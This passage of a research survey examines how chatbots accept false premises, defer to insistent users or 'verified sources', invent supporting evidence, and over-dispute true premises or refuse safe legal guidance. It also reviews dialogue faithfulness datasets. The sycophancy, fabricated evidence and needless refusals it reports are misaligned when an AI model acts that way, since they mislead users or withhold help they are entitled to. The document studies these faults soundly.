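Lachenmaier and colleagues tested whether language models would correct such premises. They took 38 policy claims from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German tool that shows voters where parties stand, and used the positions of four parties in the 2024 European election. From these they built 882 loaded questions in German, each presupposing the opposite of a party's real position. One question was whether voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls within the EU, though the AfD supports them. They also asked directly whether each party held each position. GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B answered every question three times, and seven annotators read the answers to the loaded ones.

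| Model | Accepted the false premise | Unclear | Rejected it | Direct questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% | 51.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% | 61.6% |

Ignorance explains only part of this. For some positions, GPT-4o had got all six direct answers right, three where the right answer was yes and three where it was no. When loaded questions concerned those positions, it still rejected the false premise all three times in only about 53% of cases. GPT-4o was also much better at direct questions when the right answer was yes (89.5%) than when it was no (63.6%). Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to face-saving, the human habit of avoiding open disagreement to spare the other person embarrassment.

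The same group's companion study, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025), used blatant falsehoods. Each of its 1,104 prompts placed a politician at a rival party's conference, doing something ordinary, such as giving a speech, or odd, such as a magic show. The same three models answered each prompt three times. GPT-4o now rejected 84.1% of the false premises, but Llama rejected only 15.6% and Mistral 2.4%. One prompt asked whether the AfD resented one of its leaders for holding a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. The event never happened, but Llama answered yes and invented criticism from some members that it was cooperation with a party they reject.

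Plausibility made a large difference. GPT-4o accepted 18.1% of the false premises when the activity was ordinary and 1.9% when it was odd. Sieker and colleagues note a similar tendency in people, who are more likely to go along with "I have to take my dog to the vet" than with "I have to take my penguin to the vet". This is a problem for a checker because the premises that do the most damage in an advice conversation tend to be plausible, such as a landlord agreeing to accept a text.

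### Newer models and persistent users

All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and two of them are small. Newer models do better but still have the problem. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions at five strengths, from a neutral query to a demand for an article proving the claim. They tested models from 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. The range was 37% to 70% for the strongest wording. However, asking for a persuasive article is also a writing task, so a model that complies doesn't show that it took the claim to be true.

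The researchers also read 240 failures by two of the open models. In about 12% of them, the model fabricated evidence for the user's claim. This is worse for anyone checking attribution than if the model had simply accepted the claim, because the reply seems to have a source.

Shapira and colleagues found that frontier models differ widely in how often they adopt an answer suggested by the user. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, in a test where the suggestion was right for half of the questions. But Opus also resisted the same suggestion when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. It adopted the suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, even though doing so would often have improved its answer. Prompts that told the models not to defer to the user also made them less likely to adopt answers from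 good sources. Shapira and colleagues conclude that giving in to users is an excess of a useful ability, that of revising an answer when given new information.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, are more hopeful that deference to sources can be separated from deference to users. They credited the same wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. Seven of eight models gave up between 45% and 88% of their correct answers when the wrong one was credited to the source, and in most models the source had more effect than the user. In three families of open models, they found one direction in the model's internal activity that mostly controlled deference to sources and another that mostly controlled deference to users. Removing the source direction from Qwen3.5, for instance, cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage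 points and agreement with a wrong user by 17. This partial separation fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that about a third of the weights they identified in two small models served both behaviours.

The label's effect matters when a system keeps a memory of conversations. If the system summarises the tenancy conversation and files "landlord accepts notice by text" under verified facts, these results suggest that its later replies will rely on that claim more than they would have relied on the tenant's own words.

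Users can also change a model's answer simply by insisting. In one conversation in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), the user believes that swimming straight after a meal causes dangerous stomach cramps. The model corrects this, holds its position through three rounds of pushback, and gives in on the fifth turn. *Stop Listening to Me!* (2026) cites an earlier medical study in which models went along with false information at rates of up to 100% when users insisted that it was accurate. The specific answer a user puts forward seems to matter more than the fact of disagreement. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the two and found that, for short factual questions, nearly all of the effect came from the answer.

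A checker should count a claim repeated by the same source only once. If a tenant says five times that the landlord agreed, an assistant that gives in the fifth time has no more support for the claim than it had the first time, because the tenant is still one source.

### Accepting a premise without counting it as support

Assistants should not challenge every premise they can't confirm. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions that people had asked ChatGPT and found a false presupposition in only about 13. They also tested how well models could tell true presuppositions from false ones. On questions about encyclopedia facts, Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly rejected 93.7% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 76.3% of the true ones, the best result for true presuppositions in any setting.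 On questions about cancer, it accepted only 31% of the true ones.

Suppose 100 ordinary questions contained 100 premises, one each, with 13 of them false. At the better of those two rates, the model would catch about 12 of the false premises and wrongly dispute about 21 of the true ones. Wang and colleagues found that, with this mix of questions, answering directly gave better results overall than any of the methods designed to catch false premises. They caution that the share of false premises may be higher in medicine and law, where people know less about the subject. The main fault they identify is that models reject premises they can't prove.

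Refusing to answer can also fail the user. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, when she was actually in the majority. A reply that invents her reasons fails, but so does one that declines to discuss the case, because the user needed the correction. Likewise, telling a tenant "I cannot give legal advice about housing law" avoids giving a false deadline but withholds guidance that would have been safe to give.

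An assistant can reasonably take many premises on trust when deciding how to reply, but strict checking should govern what a checker records as supported. Accepting a premise for the sake of the conversation is not evidence for it, so the checker can still mark it as unsupported, which does not mean false. The two practices conflict only when a reply states an accepted premise as fact.

An assistant can usually avoid that with a few extra words. In the tenancy conversation, it could have said, "The agreement calls for a signed letter and doesn't mention texts. You say your landlord agreed to one, so it would be worth getting that in writing. If the text counts as notice from 3 May, the tenancy ends on 31 May and the deposit is due by 10 June." The documents and the tenant's word are enough to support every factual claim in this version. The dates are the same, but the tenant can see that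 they depend on the text being valid.

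## May a checker rely on what the speakers left unsaid?

Even a checker that accepts every turn of a conversation as evidence will encounter accurate statements that no turn contains. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) gives the example of a chat in which Greg tells Betsy that he has to stay late at work and asks her to pick Johnny up. She answers that she has to work long hours too, and that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is probably right, although neither of them says so.

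They don't say so because they both know it. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in a conversation follow certain maxims. His maxim of Quantity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* summarises it, is to be as informative as the conversation requires and no more. Telling Betsy who Johnny is would break this maxim. A transcript therefore tends to omit what the speakers are surest of, and anyone who describes the conversation to an outsider has to put some of it back.

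### Four kinds of inference

| Kind of inference | What someone says | What a reader concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night. | He was in Baghdad on Sunday night. |
| Conversational implicature | "I'm low on gas." "There is a station around the corner." | The station is open and has fuel. |
| Background knowledge | There are Algerians in Paris. | There are Algerians in France. |
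| Circumstantial inference | Peyton has been asking for a video game. Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." | Peyton is Cameron's daughter. |

A logical consequence can't be false if the original statement is true. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) give the Baghdad example in *Local Textual Inference*, where they show how much can depend on one word. If Ames was a clever spy, he was a spy, but if he was an alleged spy, he may not have been.

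A conversational implicature depends on the assumption that the speaker is trying to help. A driver who is low on fuel and is told about a petrol station assumes it is open, because mentioning a closed one would be useless. The speaker can cancel the implicature without contradiction by adding "but it may be shut by now".

The conclusion about France needs a fact that the text doesn't contain, but a checker can confirm that fact in any atlas. A checker can't look up whether Peyton is Cameron's daughter, a detail that appeared in one machine-written summary. The word "honey" could refer to a daughter, but also to a son or a partner.

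The tenancy conversation contains several such unstated steps. When the tenant says "I texted on 3 May", they leave out who received the text and what was in it. The tenant would have no reason to mention the text unless it told the landlord about moving out, so both details are implicatures. Getting from 31 May to a deposit deadline of 10 June requires knowing that May has 31 days. Zaenen and colleagues place the calendar on the border between knowledge of language and knowledge of the world, and think that any system for drawing inferences from text should be able to use it. If the assistant noted that the landlord was a private individual and not a letting agency, that would be a circumstantial inference. Informal arrangements about notice make a private landlord more likely, but agencies also send texts.

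### How often summaries contain circumstantial inferences

Ferracane and colleagues introduced circumstantial inference as a category of error in dialogue summaries. They had GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, summarise short messenger chats written by linguists (SAMSum) and real spoken dialogues (DialogSum). Two linguists marked every passage in the summaries that misrepresented the conversation or lacked evidence in it. Their instructions exempted common knowledge and logical inferences. One of the researchers, also a linguist, then sorted the marked passages by type.

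About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one marked passage. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the errors from the two newer language models, compared with 1% for BART, an older and smaller model trained to write summaries. More than half of BART's errors were logical ones, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced "not", compared with 17% of the newer models' errors. The newer models' mistakes were therefore more plausible on average and harder for a reader to notice.

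Automatic detectors also had trouble with them. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, four standard methods scored between 40% and 50% at telling which of the language models' summaries contained errors. Asking ChatGPT directly scored 60% to 62%. The best method scored 70% by giving ChatGPT a separate prompt for each type of error, which helped noticeably with circumstantial inferences. That method was much worse at finding the exact words at fault.

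These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date. Later studies have found related behaviour in newer models, although none repeats the experiment. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 sentences from document summaries, some written by GPT-5. About 9% of the sentences were correct only with the help of outside knowledge. For example, one summary said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had won the Masters six times, whereas the article said only that he had collected six green jackets, which are awarded to Masters winners. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful even with outside knowledge allowed.

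*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) reports a case closer to circumstantial inference, from a spoken search task in which models had to track what each participant believed. A Gemma model concluded from a single "yes" that the person searching knew where a platform and a cubicle were, but the reference record for that moment contains no such belief.

### Three standards for inferences

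Assistants also explain, evaluate and draw conclusions, and these statements need a different test from restated facts. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CogniBench*, call them cognitive statements. They judge a restated fact simply by whether the source supports it, but they put a cognitive statement through up to three tests in order:

- **Rational:** it is reasonable to believe, even without direct evidence in the source.
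- **Grounded:** it follows logically from information in the source.
- **Unequivocal:** it is the only reasonable conclusion, with no subjective element.

They borrowed the idea from the way courts treat circumstantial evidence. The unequivocal test follows a Canadian Supreme Court decision under which circumstantial evidence can prove guilt only if guilt is the one reasonable inference from the proven facts. The tests give four labels:

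| Label | Tests passed | Source | Statement in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | none | history of Piccadilly Circus station | The station has a modern, minimalist look. |
| Speculative | rational | one American footballer's career | Life after football can be hard for many players. |
| Reliable | rational, grounded | a highway serves certain communities | It is an important route in the region. |
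| Unequivocal | all three | age limit for entering shops that mostly sell alcohol | The policy helps keep the products from underage customers. |

The dataset has 2,516 labelled sentences, mostly generated by GPT-4, from multi-turn conversations about Wikipedia passages. Two annotators judged each sentence, with a third review if they disagreed. They agreed on 96% of sentences when they applied the tests in order, compared with 92% when they chose a label directly.

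The source did not support 13.9% of the restated facts. Only 2.6% of the cognitive statements failed the rational test, but a further 62.2% failed the grounded one. The share of cognitive statements that counts as hallucinated is either 2.6% or 64.8%, depending on which test the checker uses. Tang and colleagues use the higher figure, but many of the statements it includes are as harmless as the remark about retired footballers. The choice of test matters more as a conversation goes on, because cognitive statements rose from about 15% of the total in the first turns to about 50% in the last.

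Detection scores on CogniBench are easy to misread. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of a detector's flags that are right with the share of hallucinations that it catches. GPT-4 with a simple prompt scored 46.8 out of 100 on restated facts and 66.0 on cognitive statements, so it might seem better at judging inferences. But hallucinations are far more common among the cognitive statements. A detector that flagged every one of them would be right 64.8% of the time and miss nothing, for an F1 score of

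$$\frac{2 \times 0.648 \times 1}{0.648 + 1} \approx 0.79.$$

This is approximate because Tang and colleagues weight sentences by their length. Their own small detector, CogniDet, also fell below that mark, scoring 73.8 on cognitive statements. Only their labelling procedure exceeded the mark, with 81.9. The procedure gives GPT-4 examples of right and wrong labels, asks it five times and takes the majority verdict.

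### When the speakers share less than they think

Filling in what speakers left unsaid works only if they actually share it. In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 online chats in which one person helped another fix a problem with Ubuntu, an operating system. Annotators looked for friction, meaning disruptions caused by the two people having different ideas of what they had already established.

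In one chat, the helper says that the `cd` command, which changes folders, should be easy. Three turns later, the other person asks what to type for it. If someone had summarized the chat before that question and written that both people knew how to use `cd`, most readers would have found the claim reasonable, but it would have been wrong. In another chat, the helper suggests trying a command, and the other person types the word "try" as part of it and gets an error because no such command exists.

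Friction occurred in 61% of the chats. It appeared in 32 of the 60 chats that solved the problem and 38 of the 59 that made no progress, but with so few chats the difference could be chance. Chats with friction averaged 49 turns, compared with 20 for those without.

Sarkar and colleagues also asked language models to find the episodes of friction. GPT-4o, the most accurate model they tested, found 71% of them, but only 40% of the episodes it flagged were real. It did better when someone openly asked for clarification. A checker that reads a transcript has the same difficulty. Speakers may leave something unsaid because they both know it, or because one wrongly assumes that the other does.

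People can also overestimate what an assistant has seen. In *Conversational common ground* (2026), the linguist Mark Liberman describes asking Claude when Fable 5 would become available. He typed the question just below a note in the app saying that the new model, Claude Fable 5, was unavailable, but Claude answered about a video game called Fable. One reader suggested that the app displayed the note without sending it to Claude. If so, a checker would be wrong to count the note as knowledge that Liberman and Claude shared.

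### The strict rule and the lenient rule

Under a strict rule, a claim passes only if it is directly inferable from the evidence. Under a lenient rule, it passes if a competent participant would take it as understood. For background knowledge, the difference is easy to write down. Let $D$ be the source and $E$ the relevant facts about the world. Ding and colleagues put a sentence $s$ in a category of its own, called Out-Dependent, when

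$$D \not\models s \quad\text{and}\quad D \cup E \models s,$$

that is, when the source doesn't guarantee $s$ but the source and the outside facts together do. A strict checker fails these sentences, and a lenient one passes those that use facts any participant would know. Circumstantial inferences don't fit this formula, because even with every relevant fact from an encyclopedia, Johnny might be Greg's nephew.

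The best argument for strictness is that other people may rely on the result without being able to check it. Ferracane and colleagues contrast guessing a family relationship with inferring that a patient has diabetes from a discussion of blood sugar. A patient might discuss blood sugar because of a routine test or a relative's illness. If the inference goes into a medical record, a doctor who wasn't in the room may read it as a diagnosis. Tang and colleagues likewise recommend the unequivocal standard for systems that act as doctors, judges or traders.

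A strict rule also means that checkers don't have to decide which facts everyone knows. Zaenen and colleagues found that an early test set was inconsistent about this. It required systems to know that BSE stands for bovine spongiform encephalopathy, but not that "Teen Spirit" is short for the Nirvana song "Smells Like Teen Spirit". Whatever the rule, annotators who know different things will disagree about what counts as common knowledge.

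There is a good case for the lenient rule too, because the strict one can miss the point of a conversation. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Diane asks whether Sophie would like to go to a party and Sophie says, "I am too tired." A strict summary can report that Sophie said she was tired, but not that she would rather not go, which is what Diane wanted to know. In a casual summary for Greg and Betsy, calling Johnny their son does no harm, and they would notice at once if it were wrong.

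In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) defend a lenient standard on philosophical grounds. They hold that a text supports a statement if a typical human reader would be justified in inferring the statement from what the text says. They argue that strict logic can give the wrong answer in ordinary cases. It rejects the inference from being in Paris to being in France, since Paris could in principle become part of another country, but it accepts that a few axioms entail an obscure theorem even if no reader could see the connection.

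Their word "justified" matters in the tenancy example. An earlier definition required only that people would typically infer that the statement was probably true. Many people who read that the landlord agreed to a text would infer that the text was valid notice. But they would be justified only if they knew that the landlord could waive the signed letter. That isn't common knowledge, so the claim fails even under a sensible lenient rule.

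Leniency can lead to errors in long conversations. Korman and colleagues point out that support in their sense can disappear when more text arrives, as happened with the `cd` command. Support also doesn't reliably carry over from one inference to the next. Suppose that the landlord probably meant to accept a text, that such consent is probably enough to replace the letter, and that the notice period then probably runs from the day of the text. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, all three hold only about 51% of the time, yet a lenient checker that accepts each step can approve the final claim.

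In practice, which rule applies often depends on the choice of checker. Havaldar and colleagues trained a model on each of four standard datasets for judging whether one text supports another, then tested it on implied and explicit conclusions. All four versions recognised at least 90% of the explicit conclusions, but three recognised only 50% to 53% of the implied ones, so those three were neither consistently strict nor consistently lenient. Newer LLM judges can be too lenient. Ding and colleagues gave theirs a definition of the Out-Dependent category, but the judges still marked most such sentences as faithful.

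A checker should reject some errors under either rule. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in dialogue summaries, lists turning a question into a statement as one type of error. A tenant who asks whether a text counts as notice has not said that it does, and the speakers' shared understanding does not turn the question into a claim.

Rather than pass or fail every claim, a checker can record whether the claim is stated outright, implied, or dependent on a named outside fact, and let whoever uses the result decide whether to accept it. Ding and colleagues required their annotators to cite a reliable web page for every Out-Dependent sentence, so that others could inspect the evidence for the background knowledge. Evidence for a circumstantial inference usually has to come from the people involved. For example, before a system writes "diabetes" in a patient's record, it can ask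 whether anyone has diagnosed it.

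## What do the dialogue faithfulness datasets measure?

Researchers test faithfulness checkers on conversations that people have labelled. Whoever designs the labels has to decide, for example, whether an earlier turn can support a claim and how to treat small talk. A high score shows that a checker's results match labels based on those decisions, but the decisions may not suit the conversations the checker will be used on.

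### The conversations underneath

Much of the data comes from a few collections of conversations between people. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) describes three of them. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one person plays an apprentice who wants to learn about a topic, and the other plays a wizard who can see passages from Wikipedia. For each reply, the wizard picks a piece of text, typically one or two sentences, as evidence.

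CMU-DoG consists of conversations about films, with each reply paired with a section of a Wikipedia article. Either both people can read the article, or only one can and has to persuade the other to watch the film. TopicalChat covers many subjects, and its participants received facts from Reddit, Wikipedia and news articles. The evidence for a reply averages 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in TopicalChat.

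The conversations in QReCC are more like search sessions, in which a user asks factual questions. They extend dialogues from three existing collections, including the 2019 edition of TREC CAsT.

### Most of the human replies lack support

Rashkin and colleagues applied AIS to human-written replies, 200 from QReCC and 200 from Wizard of Wikipedia. The source supported 87.8% of the interpretable replies from QReCC, but only 15.6% of those from Wizard of Wikipedia.

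In one Wizard of Wikipedia conversation, an apprentice born and raised in Kentucky asks whether the wizard has ever been there. The wizard's evidence is a sentence that places Kentucky in the east south-central region of the United States. The wizard claims to have parents from Kentucky and to have been to the region only a few times. The evidence supports neither claim.

The wizard has not broken any rules, because the collection was designed to produce engaging conversations as well as informative ones, and workers could use the documents as they saw fit. People can also vouch for where their own parents come from, but under AIS, only the document counts as evidence.

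Failures in QReCC can be much smaller. One reply says that "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The passage, which is about Liverpool Football Club, names the musical but not the year.

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) audited the three chattier collections. Two linguists found unsupported content in 62.0% of the replies they read from Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.5% from CMU-DoG and 63.9% from TopicalChat. In each collection, the most common kind of unsupported content was opinions, feelings and personal experiences. Rashkin and colleagues' figure for Wizard of Wikipedia is worse partly because they used only replies to turns containing a question mark, and a question like "have you ever been there?" invites a personal answer.

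### What models learned from these replies

Dialogue systems of the time learned to converse by imitating such collections. Dziri, Milton and colleagues trained three systems on each collection, and the same linguists read samples of their output. This table gives the share of replies with unsupported content:

| Collection | Human replies | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
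| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2 is a general language model, while DoHA processes the evidence and the conversation separately. CTRL is GPT-2 with control tokens that steer it towards objective, supported statements. It did much better than people on Wizard of Wikipedia, but the linguists marked 42% of its replies there as uncooperative, meaning they were supported but responded poorly to what the other person had said. Most of these copied large chunks of the evidence.

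Whether models amplify the unsupported content in their training data seems to depend on the model. Dziri, Milton and colleagues conclude that they do. But Rashkin and colleagues tested four systems trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, and all four scored higher on AIS than the human replies. The systems' scores ranged from 19.8% for the weakest to 92.4% for a version of T5 with controls like CTRL's.

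All these systems are small and date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores can't be used to judge current assistants. But the datasets still contain the human replies, and a metric that grades a system by its similarity to those replies will reward it for inventing personal details, such as having parents in Kentucky.

### FaithDial's edited conversations

The response of Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FaithDial*, was to have crowd workers rewrite Wizard of Wikipedia. They call a reply $u_n$ faithful to the knowledge $\mathcal{K}_n$ available at turn $n$ if some non-empty part of that knowledge guarantees it:

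$$\exists\, \Gamma_n \subseteq \mathcal{K}_n,\ \Gamma_n \neq \varnothing : \Gamma_n \models u_n.$$

The definition also mentions the dialogue history, but the condition doesn't use it. An earlier turn can't make a reply faithful.

In one conversation, a user who would love to learn to surf but is terrified of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The evidence is a sentence describing what a surfer does. The original wizard claims to love surfing. In the edited version, the wizard explains that it is a bot and can't surf, says it is sorry about the user's fear of sharks, and then paraphrases the evidence.

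This reply also fails the definition if we read it literally. A sentence about surfing doesn't guarantee that the speaker is a bot or that the user fears sharks. The first comes from the role the workers were writing for, and the second from the user's message. In practice, the workers accepted some things that the definition leaves out but any sensible reader would accept.

The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies. They also changed 28.1% of the user's turns, because the user's next message often no longer made sense after an edited reply. Three other workers judged 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% faithful, compared with 20.9% in an audit of the original collection.

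Training on FaithDial, the edited version of Wizard of Wikipedia, also helped. Human raters found unsupported content in 55.8% of replies from a T5 model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia and 23.2% of replies from one trained on FaithDial. The improvement was larger for questions that the evidence couldn't answer. The best model trained on FaithDial handled 83.2% of these appropriately, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia.

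### BEGIN's three labels

Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues built the BEGIN dataset to test automatic metrics. They trained four systems (GPT-2, T5, DoHA and a T5-based version of CTRL) on each of the three more conversational collections, and gathered at least 1,000 replies from each of the twelve combinations. Removing toxic replies left 12,288.

Three annotators judged each reply, and the majority decided the label. They saw one knowledge snippet, the previous turn and the reply, and nothing from earlier in the conversation. They chose between three labels:

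| Label | Meaning | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully attributable | The snippet supports all the information in the reply. | 23.5% |
| Not attributable | The reply contains something the snippet can't verify, including opinions and personal stories. | 70.1% |
| Generic | The reply is too bland or vague to share any new information. | 6.4% |

"Not attributable" covers several faults. In one TopicalChat example, the evidence mentions Ringo Starr and George Carlin as narrators of *Thomas the Tank Engine*, then gives a fact about the number of *Pokémon* episodes. DoHA's reply was that Ringo Starr created *Pokémon* and George Carlin directed it. This reply gets the same label as an off-topic remark or a true detail missing from the evidence. In a pilot study, the researchers tried separate labels for unsupported, contradictory and off-topic replies, but found the boundaries too hard to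 define.

The generic label is for replies such as "Sorry, I'm not sure about this topic". These fail the "According to" test because no document can support a statement about what the speaker is unsure of. But Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues didn't want metrics to penalize ordinary parts of conversation as heavily as misleading statements, and they would rather a system admit ignorance than invent an answer. The label doesn't record whether the admission was justified, so a system that says it isn't sure gets "generic" even when the answer is in the snippet.

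BEGIN shows annotators only the previous turn, so they would struggle with the tenancy conversation. Before the assistant's last reply, the tenant asks, "I texted on 3 May, when does it end?" Without the earlier turns about notice and the deposit, an annotator would have to guess what "it" was. BEGIN also skips the interpretability check that comes first in AIS, because over 90% of the conversational replies in the AIS study had passed it. But the AIS annotators could read the whole conversation.

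### Checking claims against Wikipedia

Other datasets borrow their task from fact-checking, which requires finding the evidence first. *DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) contains 22,245 conversational claims, each the last utterance of a conversation based on Wizard of Wikipedia. Workers used sentences from Wikipedia to label each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information", and they could search for more if the sentences they saw weren't enough.

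About half of the claims in DialFact are replies that workers wrote to fit an assigned label. The others come from automatic methods, such as negating a true reply, swapping one name for another or having a model fill in blanks from the wrong evidence. For each conversation, DialFact includes only the four machine-made claims that existing models were least certain about. This makes the test demanding, but its errors are not representative of those a chatbot would make. The dataset has 7,298 refuted claims and 7,281 supported ones.

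DialFact's third label, "not enough information", covers both personal remarks with nothing to verify and factual claims that the evidence doesn't settle. If someone asks whether you have ever been to Ireland, "I haven't been but want to!" is the first kind and "I heard it's the most popular tourist location in Europe!" is the second. About 41% of the claims with this label are personal remarks. The dataset's statistics list them separately, but a checker that gives only the three verdicts doesn't distinguish them from unsettled factual claims.

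In *FineDialFact*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) divided replies into short claims and labelled each one. People wrote some of the replies, and language models, including Llama 3 and GPT, wrote the rest without being told to make mistakes. Of the 1,000 claims, 381 were supported, 97 were refuted and 522 had too little evidence to judge. This mix is very different from DialFact's, and a checker tuned to expect as many refuted claims as supported ones would probably raise too many false alarms on *FineDialFact*.

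Annotators checked each claim against both Wikipedia passages and the dialogue history. It isn't clear how much the history affected their verdicts, because the task's formal definition bases the verdict on the retrieved passages. Annotators may have used the earlier turns only to understand the claim.

FADE tests a narrower skill. *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems* (2023) studies the mistakes of systems that draw on a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about people, places and things. It then builds FADE by altering the entities in replies to imitate those mistakes. A checker has to say whether a reply contains such an error and which words are wrong.

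### Labels for whole conversations

*DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,103 dialogues in which two copies of ChatGPT or GPT-4 talk to each other for six to ten rounds. The dialogues include questions about general knowledge, tasks such as finding a bus route, small talk and mathematics problems. Annotators labelled each dialogue as a whole, marked where any error occurred and explained it. They found errors in 43% of them.

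DiaHalu has five types of error. "Non-factual" means false about the world, and "reasoning error" covers mistakes in the mathematics dialogues. "Irrelevance" means going off topic. "Incoherence" includes contradicting an earlier turn, which BEGIN's annotators could have noticed only if that turn was the previous one. "Overreliance" means trusting the context too much and answering something unanswerable. Of these labels, it comes closest to covering a false premise.

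DiaHalu's dialogues don't come with documents, so it isn't strictly a test of attribution. A checker that needs evidence has to get it elsewhere. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes one way to do this for the 210 task-oriented dialogues: building a database from the text of the dialogue being checked. Such a database can expose a contradiction between two turns, but if both speakers repeat the same mistake, the mistake becomes part of the evidence.

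mtRAG is a test of systems that retrieve passages before they answer. Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *MTRAG*, had trained annotators hold conversations with a live system over four sets of documents: Wikipedia pages, financial advice from a web forum, government websites and technical documentation. At each turn the annotator wrote a question, corrected the set of retrieved passages, and repaired the answer that the model Mixtral 8x7B had drafted. They repaired 92% of the answers. The result was 110 conversations with an average of 7.7 questions each, which give 842 tasks. In each task, a system receives the conversation so far and has to answer the latest question.

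Evidence is harder to find for later questions in a conversation. With the best of the three search methods, the top five results contained 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions, but only 47% for later ones. One cause is questions that make no sense on their own, such as "its address?" after an exchange about the head of Apple. But the figure was only 48% even for later questions that did make sense on their own, so rewriting questions to be self-contained won't be enough to fix the problem. Searching with the whole conversation was worse than searching with the last question, since it often returned the same passages repeatedly.

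mtRAG also labels each question as answerable, partly answerable, unanswerable or merely conversational, like "thank you". This makes up for the weakness in BEGIN's generic label, because "I don't know" is a good response to an unanswerable question and a poor one to an answerable question. Katsis and colleagues tested nine language models and found that all of them struggled, especially with unanswerable questions and later turns. Those models date from early 2025 or before.

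### The same reply under different rules

The datasets disagree about almost everything that a checker needs to know:

| Dataset | Size | Origin of replies | Evidence | What gets a label | Labels | Can earlier turns be support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | 12,288 replies | Four systems, three collections | One snippet | Reply | Fully attributable, not attributable, generic | No |
| FaithDial | 5,649 dialogues, 50,761 utterances | Human replies, edited by workers | Wikipedia snippet | Each wizard reply | Supported, partly or fully unsupported, generic, uncooperative | No |
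| DialFact | 22,245 claims | Automatic methods and crowd workers | Wikipedia sentences | Last utterance | Supported, refuted, not enough information | No, only context |
| FADE | A series of datasets | Replies with altered entities | Knowledge graph | Reply and its words | Hallucinated or not | Not judged; labels mark the alterations |
| DiaHalu | 1,103 dialogues | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | None supplied | Whole dialogue | No error, or one of five types | They can reveal contradictions |
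| FineDialFact | 1,000 claims | Language models and people | Wikipedia passages, with dialogue history | Each claim in the last reply | Supported, refuted, not enough information | Unclear |
| mtRAG | 110 conversations, 842 tasks | Mixtral drafts, repaired by people | Passages from four sets of documents | Each question | Answerable, partly answerable, unanswerable, conversational | Yes |

If annotators judged the assistant's last reply in the tenancy conversation against the tenancy agreement, BEGIN's rules would class it as not attributable, because the agreement doesn't contain either date. DialFact's rules would class it as not enough information. mtRAG's annotators had to write answers that were faithful to "the passages or earlier turns", so they could accept both dates based on the tenant's message and the assistant's earlier statement that the text was valid.

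In mtRAG, however, an annotator would probably have repaired that earlier statement before asking the next question, and later tasks include the repaired version. This resembles the rule that admits only verified claims, with a person doing the verification. It keeps the test fair, but it also means that no system has to work from its own earlier mistakes.

### User assertions, dependent claims and long histories

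These datasets hardly cover claims made by users. FaithDial lets users bring up any facts they like but doesn't label those facts. DiaHalu kept the simulated user accurate in its general-knowledge and task-oriented dialogues, so the assistant had little chance to go along with a user's mistake. None of the label sets distinguishes "you said your landlord agreed" from "your landlord agreed". BEGIN's annotators would mark both as not attributable if the snippet didn't mention the agreement.

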